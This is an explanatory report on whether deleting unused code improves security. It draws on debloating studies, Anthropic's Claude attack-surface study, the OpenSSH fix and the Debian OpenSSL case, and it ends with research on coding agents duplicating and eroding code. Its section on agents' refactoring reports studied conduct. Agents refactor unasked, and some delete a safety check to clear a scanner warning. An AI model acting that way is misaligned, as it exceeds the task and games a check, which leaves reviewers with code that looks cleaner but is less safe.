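In 15 versions, the gadgets covered fewer kinds of operation than before on at least one of the three measures, and no more on the others. Two versions showed no change, and four covered more kinds on at least one measure. These five versions show how little the count reveals:

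| Version | Gadgets removed | Kinds for a practical attack (11 needed) | Kinds for an attack that defeats ASLR (35 needed) | System-call gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libcurl, few features removed | 2% | 9 → 9 | 25 → 26 | 4 → 5 |
| libcurl, nearly all removed | 40% | 9 → 10 | 25 → 24 | 4 → 4 |
| Bftpd, moderate number removed | 16% | 6 → 7 | 15 → 17 | 0 → 0 |
| `grep` | 36% | 5 → 3 | 11 → 6 | 4 → 0 |
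| `tar` | 84% | 5 → 3 | 9 → 5 | 2 → 0 |

The aggressive version of libcurl lost slightly more of its gadgets than `grep` did, but it came closer to having the full set needed for a practical attack.

The count can mislead in the other direction too. Brown and Pande made a second attempt at the mildest version of libcurl, keeping a few protocols they had removed the first time. An early draft of their paper reports that this version had 9,594 gadgets, slightly more than the 9,536 in the original program. But it had one fewer system-call gadget and covered one fewer kind of operation for an attack that defeats ASLR, and they judged it an improvement.

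Debloating left attackers with a weaker set of gadgets in most of the tests, including all nine that used CHISEL. But the scan covered only short gadgets that end in a return, and it excluded libraries that load when the program starts. These include the standard C library, where earlier research had found enough gadgets to perform any computation. An attacker might therefore have been as well equipped after debloating as before.

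An attacker also can't use a gadget without first exploiting a flaw, and the deleted code may have contained that flaw. Brown and Pande's results are therefore a good reason to distrust gadget counts, but they don't show that deletion makes programs less secure overall, because the researchers didn't measure how many flaws deletion removed.

### Anthropic's search for needless exposure

In Rohlf's October 2026 study, Anthropic's security researchers tried to measure exposure more directly by using Claude to map which code an attacker could reach in 25 open-source projects. They looked for code that maintainers could remove or restrict, rather than individual bugs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that the projects contained more than five million lines of C, C++, Java, PHP and Python. The projects had more than 17,000 configuration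 options, of which 3,842 affected a security control.

Claude reported 493 issues. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*, the researchers looked for three kinds of exposure:

- code that an attacker can reach under the default settings, although no default feature needs it
- combinations of settings that weaken a protection
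- complex or security-sensitive code that runs too early, for example before a login check

The researchers also grouped the projects by who was supposed to have access. Some were public services, and others were private tools for an operator's own network. The other 11 required a login, and all 11 accidentally exposed code to strangers. Claude counted 93 unnecessary pieces of attack surface before the login in those projects, and 37 places where the program ran code or saved data too early. It also found 61 combinations of settings that silently weakened a login control.

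Settings were a problem across all the projects. Claude found 162 security-sensitive combinations that the software accepted without an error or a warning, and 94 of them silently switched off a control. One mistake appeared in four unrelated projects. An administrator could block a computer by name, but the server looked up names only if another setting told it to. In simplified form:

```python
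def is_blocked(client):
    if look_up_names:
        who = find_name(client.ip)     # "bad.example"
    else:
        who = client.ip                # "203.0.113.7"
    return who in blocked_names        # blocked_names contains "bad.example"
```

With lookups turned off, the server compares a number with a list of names, finds no match and lets the computer in.

Two settings in another project had conflicted for 21 years. One required every client to prove its identity with a certificate. The other was supposed to delay that check but cancelled it instead, so the server accepted any client.

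A tool that finds dead code would have missed both mistakes, since every line involved was in use. What attackers could reach depended on the settings as well as the code. Supporters of deletion can therefore argue for removing options that nobody needs. The 3,842 security options average about 154 per project, and 154 options make 11,781 possible pairs. A team can't test all of these by hand, and deleting one option removes 153 pairs.

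Constantin quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who said of the work that attack surface reduction is "the one thing that reliably works". The results call for some caution because Rohlf works for Anthropic, which sells the model used in the study and benefits if the model appears to find many issues. The count of 493 issues is also not a count of vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the findings in the 11 login-protected projects were not immediately exploitable on their own. An attacker would still need a flaw in the exposed code.

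### The OpenSSH case

One finding has been checked outside Anthropic, by OpenSSH's developers, who accepted it and changed their program. OpenSSH 10.4 had added experimental support for a new kind of signature that combines an established algorithm, Ed25519, with a newer one, ML-DSA-44. Krčmář's *OpenSSH 10.4 přináší podporu kvantově odolné kombinace ML-DSA 44 a Ed25519* describes the combination as resistant to quantum computers. Claude found that strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of the new code before logging in, even if the administrator had explicitly excluded this kind of signature.

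The cause was the order of two steps. The server parsed the key that a client sent and only then checked whether the administrator allowed keys of that type. Anthropic reported this with patches, and version 10.5, from August 2026, reversed the order:

```python
# before version 10.5
key = parse(data)                 # runs for any stranger
if key.type not in allowed:
    reject()

# from version 10.5
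if claimed_type not in allowed:
    reject()
key = parse(data)
```

OpenSSH credited Rohlf and claimed only a partial reduction in attack surface. That caution was justified, since Pogorelec reports that Claude later found two gaps in the new check. One let a client misrepresent the type of its key, and the other involved certificates.

The case fits the model well because moving one check put thousands of lines of code out of most strangers' reach without deleting any of them, and nobody had to find a flaw in that code first. It also shows that the check can have bugs, since it is code too.

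Deleting the 4,500 lines would have been a mistake, because the developers soon needed them. Version 10.6, from October, turned the signature on as a regular feature. *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)* (rueda, 2026) reports that on December 3 the developers made it the first choice among signature algorithms in their development version. The code had gone from experimental to preferred in under four months. On servers that allow the new type of key, the check from version 10.5 no longer stops strangers from reaching that code, so any flaws in it matter again.

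### Whether a gate stays shut

Supporters of deletion reply that a mistake can expose gated code again, a risk that deleting the code removes. Knight Capital, for example, had an old trading function behind a flag and exposed it by reusing the flag.

Anthropic's study contains plenty of evidence for this reply. In each of the 94 combinations that switched off a control, an administrator could believe that a protection was on when it wasn't. OpenSSH 10.6 fixed several more failures of this kind. Rohlf and Claude found one in options that administrators could turn off by setting them to "none". In one part of the configuration file, the server treated "none" as a file name. Another failure involved the keyword `restrict`, which limits what a key's holder may do after logging in. The server didn't fully apply it to network tunnels, but tunnels are off by default, which protected most servers.

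In the example with the 100,000-line program, flaws in the 5,000 lines behind the login add $5,000 to the expected harm if the login always works. If there is a 20% chance that a bug or a bad setting lets strangers past it, the figure becomes 0.5 × (20% × 10% + 80% × 1%) × $1 million, or $14,000. That is nearly three times as much, but far less than the $50,000 without a login. Deleting the 5,000 lines would reduce the expected harm from their flaws to zero.

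Security practitioners often rank removing code above turning features off. SC Media's *Reducing Attack Surface & Evaluating Efficiency in Agents*, a podcast episode that discusses Squidbleed, recommends removing code as one of the best steps a team can take, followed by turning off uncommon features and ancient protocols by default.

A login also doesn't stop an attacker who has an account. Turning off FTP protected Squid's users from Squidbleed because it kept everyone from using FTP through the proxy, including trusted clients.

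### When to delete and when to gate

Deleting code that nobody needs is better than restricting access to it. A restriction has to be maintained, and it has no benefit when there are no users to let through. This applies both to dead code and to features that no longer have any users.

Gating is better if only some users need the code, or if the developers expect to need it soon, as with OpenSSH's new signature. It is also better in an emergency, because an administrator can change a setting in minutes without waiting for a new release. The flaw behind OpenSSH's rushed release in November affected certain Linux systems, such as Alpine Linux, and Miller told their administrators to "IMMEDIATELY" turn off password logins or SSH altogether.

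The check that restricts access should run before the complicated code, as OpenSSH's now does, and should not rely on information the client supplies about itself. Features that few people use should be off by default, so that the code stays unreachable if an administrator overlooks the setting.

If developers don't know whether anyone still uses a feature, they can disable it by default first and delete it later. OpenSSH did this with DSA, an outdated signature algorithm. According to heise online's *OpenSSH 10 relies on standards for quantum-safe key exchange*, the server stopped accepting DSA by default in 2015. Years later, the developers also left it out of the compiled program unless the person building OpenSSH chose to include it. For most users, this had the same effect as deletion, because the code was no longer on their machines. The developers removed the source code in version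 10, about a decade after the first step.

The developers are now doing something similar with support for a few old operating systems, including QNX 6. On these systems, part of the server keeps full administrator rights after a user logs in, which let users get around some restrictions. Version 10.6 turns off the two affected features on these systems, and a future release will drop support for them unless their users help to build an alternative. If nobody offers to help, the developers will have better evidence that they can safely delete the code.

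## The view that deletion carries risks of its own

OpenSSH's developers took about ten years to delete DSA, which gave its users plenty of time to object. Most deletions happen much faster, once a tool or a programmer concludes that nothing uses the code. People who are wary of deletion argue that this conclusion is often wrong and that the mistake can be hard to notice. Someone will complain if a feature disappears, but a program that has lost a protection may keep working normally until somebody attacks it.

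### How people decide that code is unused

The simplest way to check whether a function is used is to search for its name. If the name appears only in the function's own definition, nothing seems to call it. Linters, which check source code for common mistakes, do a more careful version of this search. Vulture, for example, lists the functions, imports and variables that a Python program doesn't seem to use.

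Both methods miss calls whose names the program puts together while it runs. Here is part of a website that restricts some of its pages:

```python
def check_payroll(user):                      # a search finds no callers
    return user.department == "finance"

def may_open(page, user):
    check = globals().get("check_" + page)    # builds the name "check_payroll"
    if check is None:
        return True                           # this page has no check
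    return check(user)
```

When someone opens the payroll page, `may_open` joins "check_" to "payroll" and calls the function with that name. The full name appears only in the function's definition, so a search makes `check_payroll` look unused. If a programmer deletes the function, the site finds no check for the payroll page and lets everyone in instead of crashing.

A call graph is a map of which functions call which. A tool that traces this graph from the program's entry point, as Go's linker does, finds some dead code that a search misses, such as two functions that call only each other. But like a search, it misses the call to `check_payroll`, because the name doesn't exist until the program runs.

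Test coverage avoids this problem by recording which lines run during the program's tests. If one of the tests opens the payroll page, `check_payroll` is recorded as used. Deleting everything else requires a very accurate record, and *Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode* (2020) combined four coverage tools to get one. But even a perfect record shows only what the tests run. Code that nobody tested looks unused, and a dead function looks used if it has its own test.

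Tracing in production records which code runs while people use the program, so it misses code that didn't run during the recording, which often includes error handling and recovery. Suppose a routine that repairs a damaged database runs once a year on average, at random times. The chance that it runs during 30 days of tracing is 1 − e^(−30/365), or about 8%, so the trace will probably show it as unused. The team would need to trace for three years to have a 95% chance of seeing it run. Code that rejects malicious input has the same problem, because it may not run until an attack happens.

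### An application that passed all its tests

Ponta, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *The Used, the Bloated, and the Vulnerable*, tested three Java tools on a commercial application from SAP, the software company where they worked. The application processes documents about energy measurements. Its four libraries contained 2,725 classes (bundles of related functions and data), and the researchers used each tool to identify the classes the application needed. They ran one of the tools, ProGuard, twice, first removing only whole classes and then also removing unused parts of the classes that remained.

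| Version | Library classes kept | Size | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,725 | 15,033 KB | 446 |
| DepClean | 11 | 57 KB | 446 |
| Maven Shade | 12 | 58 KB | 446 |
| ProGuard, whole classes | 11 | 57 KB | 446 |
| ProGuard, parts of classes | 1 | 4 KB | 446 |

Every version passed all 446 tests. The tools also removed a class that had once contained a known vulnerability.

The researchers then checked the results by hand and found that all the tools had discarded a class the application needed. The class implemented a service that Java loads at run time. The application's code mentioned only the service's interface, and the class was named in a configuration file that none of the tools took into account. The application's developer confirmed that discarding the class would break the application.

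When the researchers told ProGuard to keep the missing class, it found that the application also needed 1,583 classes from three libraries that ProGuard had previously removed entirely. This reduced the share of library code that the application could do without from more than 99% to a little under half. The formerly vulnerable class could still be removed, so some of the security benefit remained.

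Tools that delete unused code still removed necessary code in 2025. In *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools*, Klauke, Ponta and colleagues (2025) wrote 59 small test cases covering 13 features of Java and listed by hand the code that each one needed. They tested ProGuard, Deptrim and JShrink. All three deleted necessary code, and all three failed when a program loaded classes at run time. ProGuard and JShrink also deleted all five of the methods that the test cases called through reflection. Deptrim kept those five only because it deleted nothing from those test cases.

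The researchers ran the 13 files from which a tool had removed necessary code. Nine crashed. The other four, all from ProGuard, kept running but behaved differently, which is worse because people may not notice. This can happen when one Java class inherits from another. Suppose a general `Page` class has a method `needsLogin` that returns false, and `AdminPage` inherits from `Page` but replaces the method with one that returns true. If a tool deletes the replacement, Java uses the general version and the admin page no longer requires a login.

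### Language models that look for dead code

A language model can consider what code is for as well as what calls it. DCE-LLM, the system from Chen and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. A small model called CodeBERT classifies a piece of code as normal, unused or unreachable.
2. If CodeBERT suspects dead code, the system removes one line at a time and measures how the classification changes. For a condition such as an `if`, it hides the condition instead, because removing the line would change the program's logic.
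3. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, receives the most suspicious lines, decides whether they are dead, explains why and writes a corrected version.

The second step gives each line a score:

```
score = the probability of dead code in the whole piece
      − the probability of dead code without this line
        (or zero, if the result is negative)
```

For example, CodeBERT might estimate a 90% probability that a function contains unused code, and a 20% probability after the system removes one line. That line scores 0.7 and is probably unused. Removing a useful line tends to raise the probability, because other lines may lose their purpose, so a useful line usually scores zero.

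DCE-LLM had an F1 score of 94% for unused code and 97% for unreachable code, compared with 41% and 64% for GPT-4o. IntelliJ IDEA, a popular code editor, recognised only 18 of the researchers' 62 patterns of unreachable code.

The 94% result for unused code measures how well DCE-LLM agrees with Vulture and IntelliJ IDEA, because the researchers treated those tools' reports as the correct answers. If Vulture wrongly reported `check_payroll` as unused, DCE-LLM would be scored as correct for repeating the mistake.

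The test for unreachable code was better, because the researchers inserted the dead code themselves and kept 30 of the 62 patterns out of the training data. But the programs were submissions to programming contests, so nobody had to maintain them. CodeBERT can also process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it can't trace a call between distant parts of a large program.

The models are also old. CodeBERT dates from 2020, and Qwen2-7B and GPT-4o from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. A current model that reads all of the website's code might well notice that `may_open` builds function names. But, as with Squid's FTP support, the code alone wouldn't show which features people use.

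### How often debloated programs still work

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023), the survey that separates Type I from Type II bloat, is the largest comparison of these tools. Brown, Meily and colleagues tested ten of them on 20 C and C++ programs, ranging from simple commands such as `grep` to the web server nginx.

They first tested whether each debloated program still did what it was supposed to do. They then used DIFFER, a tool they had built, to run the original and debloated programs on the same inputs and compare the results. The results should match for features the user wanted to keep and differ for features the user wanted to remove.

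| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Combinations of a tool and a program | 200 |
| Passed a test of the features to keep | 90 |
| Showed no errors or crashes in DIFFER | 65 |
| No longer contained the features to remove | 26 |

Only 13% of the combinations produced a program that passed every stage. Five of the 90 programs in the second row passed only because the tool, CHISEL, hadn't changed them. On the ten more complex programs, 22% of attempts passed the first test.

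The tools were much better at deleting code that nothing calls than at identifying features people can do without. Two of them removed only library functions that the program never called, and they succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts. The other eight mainly tried to remove unneeded features and succeeded six times in total.

Brown and colleagues warn that the test cases for a feature-removing tool have to cover unusual inputs, error handling and security checks, and that writing them can take several hours for a substantial program. Leaving one out can be dangerous because a security fix is often an extra check that ordinary inputs never trigger, so a tool that relies on ordinary test cases may delete it. CHISEL's developers reported that their tool removed known vulnerabilities, but the developers of RAZOR, a rival tool, found that CHISEL also brought back old ones.

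The security benefits were small by the measures in the study. On average, debloating hardly changed the number of kinds of gadget available to an attacker, except that one tool, Trimmer, added an average of 3.5 kinds in the four most complex programs. But in 109 of 136 debloated programs, no gadget stayed at its old address, so an attack that depended on those addresses would need rewriting.

But the researchers chose not to count the vulnerabilities that the tools removed, although removing vulnerabilities was the main benefit in Amin Azad and colleagues' study of web applications. They argue that patching a known flaw is usually easier than debloating, and that nobody can tell whether debloating has removed an unknown one, though they accept that the tools may have removed some. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that automatic debloating breaks programs than that it fails to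 make them safer.

### Two lines in Debian's OpenSSL

In April 2006, a user of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, reported a problem with OpenSSL. A tool called Valgrind was warning that OpenSSL read memory before anything had been stored there (Edge, 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*). Such a read is often a sign of a bug, and a flood of these warnings makes it hard to find real bugs in any program that uses OpenSSL.

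The warnings came from the random number generator, which programs use to create encryption keys. The generator keeps a pool of data and scrambles it to produce numbers that look random. An attacker who knows the data in the pool can work out the numbers, so the pool must contain data that nobody can predict.

Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, explains that two functions added data to the pool with an identical line:

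```c
/* In RAND_add, which puts unpredictable data into the pool */
MD_Update(&m, buf, j);

/* In RAND_bytes, which produces random numbers */
#ifndef PURIFY
MD_Update(&m, buf, j);    /* purify complains */
#endif
```

The second line was unnecessary. It added whatever was in the caller's memory, in case that made the pool less predictable, and OpenSSL already had a setting, PURIFY, that left it out. The first line was essential because it put the unpredictable data into the pool. It triggered warnings only because some callers passed it a block of memory they hadn't completely filled.

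Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, traced the warnings to these two lines. On May 1, 2006, he asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing both, and said he had no idea what effect this would have. Someone replied from an OpenSSL address, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another person wrote that the PURIFY setting had stopped the warnings, and also supported the change. Roeckx removed both lines from Debian's version.

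After that, almost the only thing that varied in the pool was the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program. There were 32,767 possible process IDs, so a given type of computer could produce only 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, generated 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 keys for each size to cover three types of computer and three variations in how OpenSSL started. An attacker could do the same in hours or days. Anyone with the full list could look up a server's public key, find the matching private key and impersonate the server.

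The flaw went unnoticed for almost 20 months. Weimer (2008), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 1571-1] New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Debian's announcement of May 13, 2008, dates the first flawed version to September 17, 2006.

Ordinary tests would not have caught it. A test of randomness usually looks for patterns in the numbers from one running program, and there were none, because the scrambling still worked. But another computer could produce the same numbers. In a reply to a reader, Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found this. Collecting keys from many computers and looking for duplicates might have worked. With 32,767 equally likely keys, a collection of about 213 has an even chance of containing two that match. But somebody would have had to suspect this kind of failure before writing such a test.

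Cox thinks someone would have noticed the flaw much sooner without the process ID, because every Debian computer of the same type would have created the same key. Luciano Bello discovered the flaw by accident when he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting duplicates. Someone else had come across it nearly a year before the announcement but didn't report it, according to the blog post *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024).

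Both lines ran and OpenSSL used their results, so neither was dead code, and Valgrind hadn't reported them as unused. The case is still a good warning about deletion, because people can make the same mistake with a report of dead code. A tool flagged a line, nobody could say what the line was for, and an identical line elsewhere was known to be unnecessary.

A proper review might have prevented the error. Roeckx's message gave the line numbers but not the function names, and Cox suspects that the people who replied never looked at the code. He thinks an OpenSSL developer who saw the old and new files side by side would probably have spotted the mistake. Edge similarly argues that Debian should have submitted the change to OpenSSL for inclusion instead of asking a general question. The OpenSSL developer who replied may also have meant only that removing the lines was fine while debugging.

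### Checks that look redundant

Some code is worth keeping even though a tool correctly reports that it can never run. This program checks twice that a user is an administrator:

```python
def delete_account(user, target):
    if not is_admin(user):
        return "Not allowed"
    remove(user, target)

def remove(user, target):
    if not is_admin(user):         # the caller has already checked this
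        raise PermissionError      # so this line can never run
    database.delete(target)
```

As long as `delete_account` is the only function that calls `remove`, the `raise` line is dead code. But suppose a programmer later adds a tool for deleting accounts in bulk, calls `remove` directly and forgets to check who is asking. Without the second check, any user could then delete everyone's accounts. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means accepting some redundancy in case another protection later fails or disappears.

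Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it moved the counting step out of Power Peg, a change that seemed harmless while nobody was using Power Peg.

A comment explaining why a defence exists makes it easier to recognise as deliberate. A test helps more, because it fails if someone deletes the defence. Here the test would call `remove` directly as an ordinary user and pass only if that produces an error.

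### What coding agents do when they tidy code

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Coding agents do it often, sometimes without being asked. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) studies agents that mix refactoring into bug fixes, and sets out criteria for judging each change. A refactoring is unsafe if, for instance, it changes the program's behaviour, breaks an interface that other programs rely on, or updates only some of the places that call a function. The paper recommends removing any refactoring that the bug fix doesn't need, even if it is safe.

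*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) measures how agents' refactoring affects security, using Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky practices. Of 2,528 files that agents had changed, 119 (4.7%) gained a security warning, 89 (3.5%) lost one, and the rest showed no change in warnings. Most of the warnings concerned risky habits rather than severe vulnerabilities. By this measure, the refactoring made little difference to security overall.

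But Bandit is poorly suited to finding protections that an agent has removed, because it looks for risky code that is present. One of its warnings shows the problem. Python's `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false, but Python can skip these statements when someone runs the program in an optimised mode. Bandit therefore warns against using them for safety checks. An agent can make the warning go away in two ways:

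```python
# Original
assert amount > 0
pay(amount)

# Fix 1: delete the check
pay(amount)

# Fix 2: replace it with one that always runs
if amount <= 0:
    raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
pay(amount)
```

The study found both kinds of change and rates the second as stronger because it keeps the check. But both remove the warning, so the first could look like an improvement if reviewers only count Bandit warnings. An agent that deletes the check to clear a Bandit warning makes much the same mistake as Debian did with Valgrind.

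These studies don't show how often agents delete a check that mattered. Running the existing tests after each change can't rule out such a deletion. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that passing tests are evidence only about the behaviour they cover. It describes differential fuzzing as a way to find some of the differences that the tests miss. A tool runs the old and new versions on many generated inputs and reports any input for which their results differ, much as DIFFER does for debloated programs. In the example above, the tool would find the missing check if it tried a negative amount. It would be less likely to catch the Debian flaw, because a random number generator is supposed to give different results each time.

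### Whether version control makes deletion safe

Supporters of deletion have a good answer to many of these examples, which is that programmers can restore a deleted function in minutes from version control, a system that stores every earlier version of their code. Programmers can also delete code in small steps, as Lunn proposed with one patch per network driver, and restore whatever turns out to have users.

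This works well for drivers because users notice when one is missing. Someone whose network card stops working after an update can ask for the driver back. In the meantime they can usually go back to the old version, so the deletion does no lasting damage.

Debian also released a small change in stages. Roeckx removed two lines, and the altered package went to Debian's "unstable" version, then to "testing" and then to "stable". Nobody complained at any stage because nothing appeared to be broken. Removing code in stages limits the harm only if someone can detect it before the next stage.

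Restoring the code in 2008 let OpenSSL make good keys again, but people had already copied weak ones to other computers, including some that had never run Debian. Weimer told users to recreate every key that the flawed versions had generated. Even good DSA keys made elsewhere were unsafe if someone had used them on an affected computer, because each DSA signature depends on a secret random number.

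Many people didn't replace their keys. Four days after the announcement, Yilek and colleagues began checking more than 50,000 web servers every day, and found weak keys on 751 of them. Of the servers that were vulnerable at the start, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Some certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a website's key, kept issuing certificates for weak keys. Even after a website replaced its key, an attacker could still use the old certificate with browsers that didn't check whether it had been cancelled.

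Some of the keys stayed in use much longer. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 study that found 31,111 SSH servers with weak Debian keys. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) reports that 855 of the 355,055 email-signing keys it examined came from the Debian flaw. They included Cisco and Oracle keys, which anyone could have used to forge signed messages from those companies.

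Restoring deleted code from version control doesn't undo what the program did while the code was missing. This matters most for code that creates keys, checks permissions, saves data or moves money. For an old driver or an export format, restoring the code is usually enough.

The previous section's model of expected harm can include this risk. In the imaginary 100,000-line program, deleting the 20,000 unreachable lines avoided $10,000 of expected harm. If wrongly deleting a protection would cost $1 million, deleting those lines would increase expected harm if the chance that they contain one is more than 1%. Deleting the 5,000 exposed lines avoided $50,000, so it would be worthwhile up to a 5% chance. Deleting unreachable code for security therefore requires stronger evidence that it contains no protection than deleting exposed code does, because the benefit is smaller.

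## How coding agents come to write duplicated and unused code

A team never has to delete code that it didn't merge, so the best time to catch unneeded code is while it is still in a pull request. Coding agents now write many of those pull requests, and a common complaint is that they write functions the project already has:

```python
def make_slug(text):               # the project already has this
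    return "-".join(text.lower().split())

def title_to_url(title):           # an agent adds this
    words = [word.lower() for word in title.split()]
    return "-".join(words)
```

Both functions turn "Hello World" into "hello-world". The new one is a semantic clone, and it passes every test that the old one passes.

### Whether agents duplicate more than people do

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared 617 pull requests that agents and people had submitted to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar jobs get similar lists. The similarity of two functions is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Each pull request then gets one score:

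```
Max Redundancy Score = the highest similarity between
    any function the pull request adds
    and any function the project already had
```

The researchers used the highest similarity rather than the average because one bad duplicate is enough to cause trouble later. They left out functions that a pull request had only moved or renamed.

As an illustration, suppose each list has just two numbers (real lists have far more), and a pull request adds two functions to a project that has two:

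| New function | Similarity to `make_slug` (4, 3) | Similarity to `send_email` (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| `title_to_url` (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| `log_error` (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.00 |

All four lists have length 5, so the cosine is the sum of the products divided by 25. For `title_to_url` and `make_slug`, that is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. This is the highest value in the table, so the pull request scores 0.96.

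In crewAI, agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on average and people's scored 0.153, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers tested only this project because the calculation took too much computation to repeat for all of them. They chose crewAI because it had the most pull requests in their dataset.

Similarity is also only a proxy for duplication, since two functions that fetch data from different services may look alike even though the project needs both. The score tends to rise with the number of functions a pull request adds, because each one is another chance for a close match. In the example, a pull request with only `log_error` would score 0.60. The paper doesn't explain how pull requests that add no functions were scored. If they counted as zero, some of the gap could arise because people submit more of them.

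Agents' and people's changes barely differed in size or complexity. In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects, agents' changes added 23.8 lines on average and people's added 23.0. Most changes had no effect on complexity, and of the 11 that added highly complex code, people wrote six and agents wrote five. If agents do duplicate more code, reviewers won't notice it from the size or complexity of a change.

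Huang and colleagues also used a language model to sort reviewers' comments by emotion. Most comments were neutral. Agents' pull requests received slightly more neutral and joyful comments, while people's received more comments expressing anger and disgust. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful, so they check that it works but not whether the project already has code that does the same thing. Another possible explanation is that reviewers have less reason to get angry at a machine. The comments came from the wider set of projects, so they don't show that anyone overlooked the duplicates in crewAI.

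### What might cause it

Researchers and engineers have suggested several causes, with very different amounts of evidence:

| Suspected cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent reads only part of the codebase | Measured, but explains only some of the duplication |
| Passing tests is the main thing that counts | Inferred, with some support from experiments |
| Agents add code more readily than they remove it | Weakly measured, and the reasons are inferred |
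| Agents leave behind the remains of abandoned attempts | Measured, and rare in successful changes |
| Agents guard against cases that can't occur | Measured in small amounts, and the reasons are inferred |

### Reading only part of the codebase

A large project doesn't fit in a model's context window, so an agent searches for files that seem relevant. If it never opens the file with `make_slug`, the function won't be in its context.

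Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested whether coding agents reuse existing code by giving them 75 series of five requests on established Python libraries. The agent's code stayed in the project after each request, but the next request started a new session with no memory of the conversation. Each request had a reference solution that called certain existing functions, and the researchers checked whether the agent read those functions and whether it called them.

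On the first request, agents read 83.6% of the relevant functions in the original library. By the fifth, they read only 35.4%. The share they called fell much less, from about 65% to 61%, averaged over the study's eight combinations of model and software. The agents could probably copy many of the calls from their own earlier code.

The coding agents became less likely to reuse functions they had written themselves. The share they reused fell from 83.9% on the second request to 69.1% on the fifth. A limited view of the code can't explain this decline, because the agents read nearly all of these functions on every request.

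An experiment with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, points the same way:

| What the request included about the agent's earlier functions | Share of them it reused |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% |
| Their complete source code | 29.2% |
| A short list of names, inputs and purposes | 67.8% |

Unlike the complete source code, the short list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, so the encouragement may have caused much of the difference. Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent's own disposition, but this attribution describes the behaviour without explaining it.

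By the fifth request, 50.8% of the series contained at least one function that the agent had rewritten instead of calling, up from 13.8% after the first. The count is cumulative, so the increase doesn't mean that agents got worse. A constant 13.8% chance of a rewrite on each request would produce 1 − 0.862⁵, or 52%, by the fifth. Duplication still accumulates at a steady rate because the copies stay in the project. The study did not compare the agents with human programmers.

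### How agents' code changes as they extend it

A single pull request shows little about how a program develops over months. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text, then has to add support for other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. At each checkpoint, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the tests.

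The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. To find wasteful lines, they wrote 137 rules for patterns such as a variable that the code uses only once. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10
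          / mass of all functions

verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both
            / all lines
```

Complexity here is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop typically adds 1. Here is a small program with 225 lines:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
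| `handle_request` | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| `load_settings` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `print_help` | 1 | 100 | 1 × 10 = 10 |

Only `handle_request` is above 10, so erosion is 120/150 = 0.80. If 30 of the lines are wasteful and 25 are duplicates, with 10 in both groups, verbosity is 45/225 = 0.20.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 shows how this happens. Over eight checkpoints, its main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The last version did the job itself, with a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Simplified, it looked like this:

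```python
if arg == "--role":
    role = next_arg
elif arg.startswith("--role="):
    role = arg[len("--role="):]
# ...and the same two branches for six more options
```

A person would probably have written one function that handles any option.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, sampling up to 30 changes from each project's history:

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
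| Projects on GitHub, latest version | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents' programs, all checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Projects on GitHub, rise per sampled change | 0.0022 | 0.0053 |
| Agents' programs, rise per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0264 |

Obscure projects scored about the same as famous ones, so comparing agents with the best human teams doesn't fully explain the gap. But the rates of decline are hard to compare, because agents add a whole set of features at each checkpoint, while a sampled change by people may fix one bug. The researchers also based their rules partly on wasteful patterns they had seen in agents' code, so the verbosity score detects agents' habits better than people's. And in the basic prompt, they told agents that they only needed to solve the specification.

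Erosion is also a poor predictor of whether the next change will work. Its correlation with the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint was close to zero, though checkpoints that followed greater erosion tended to cost slightly more. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that agents' code was harder to build on overall, but that complexity and verbosity didn't fully explain why.

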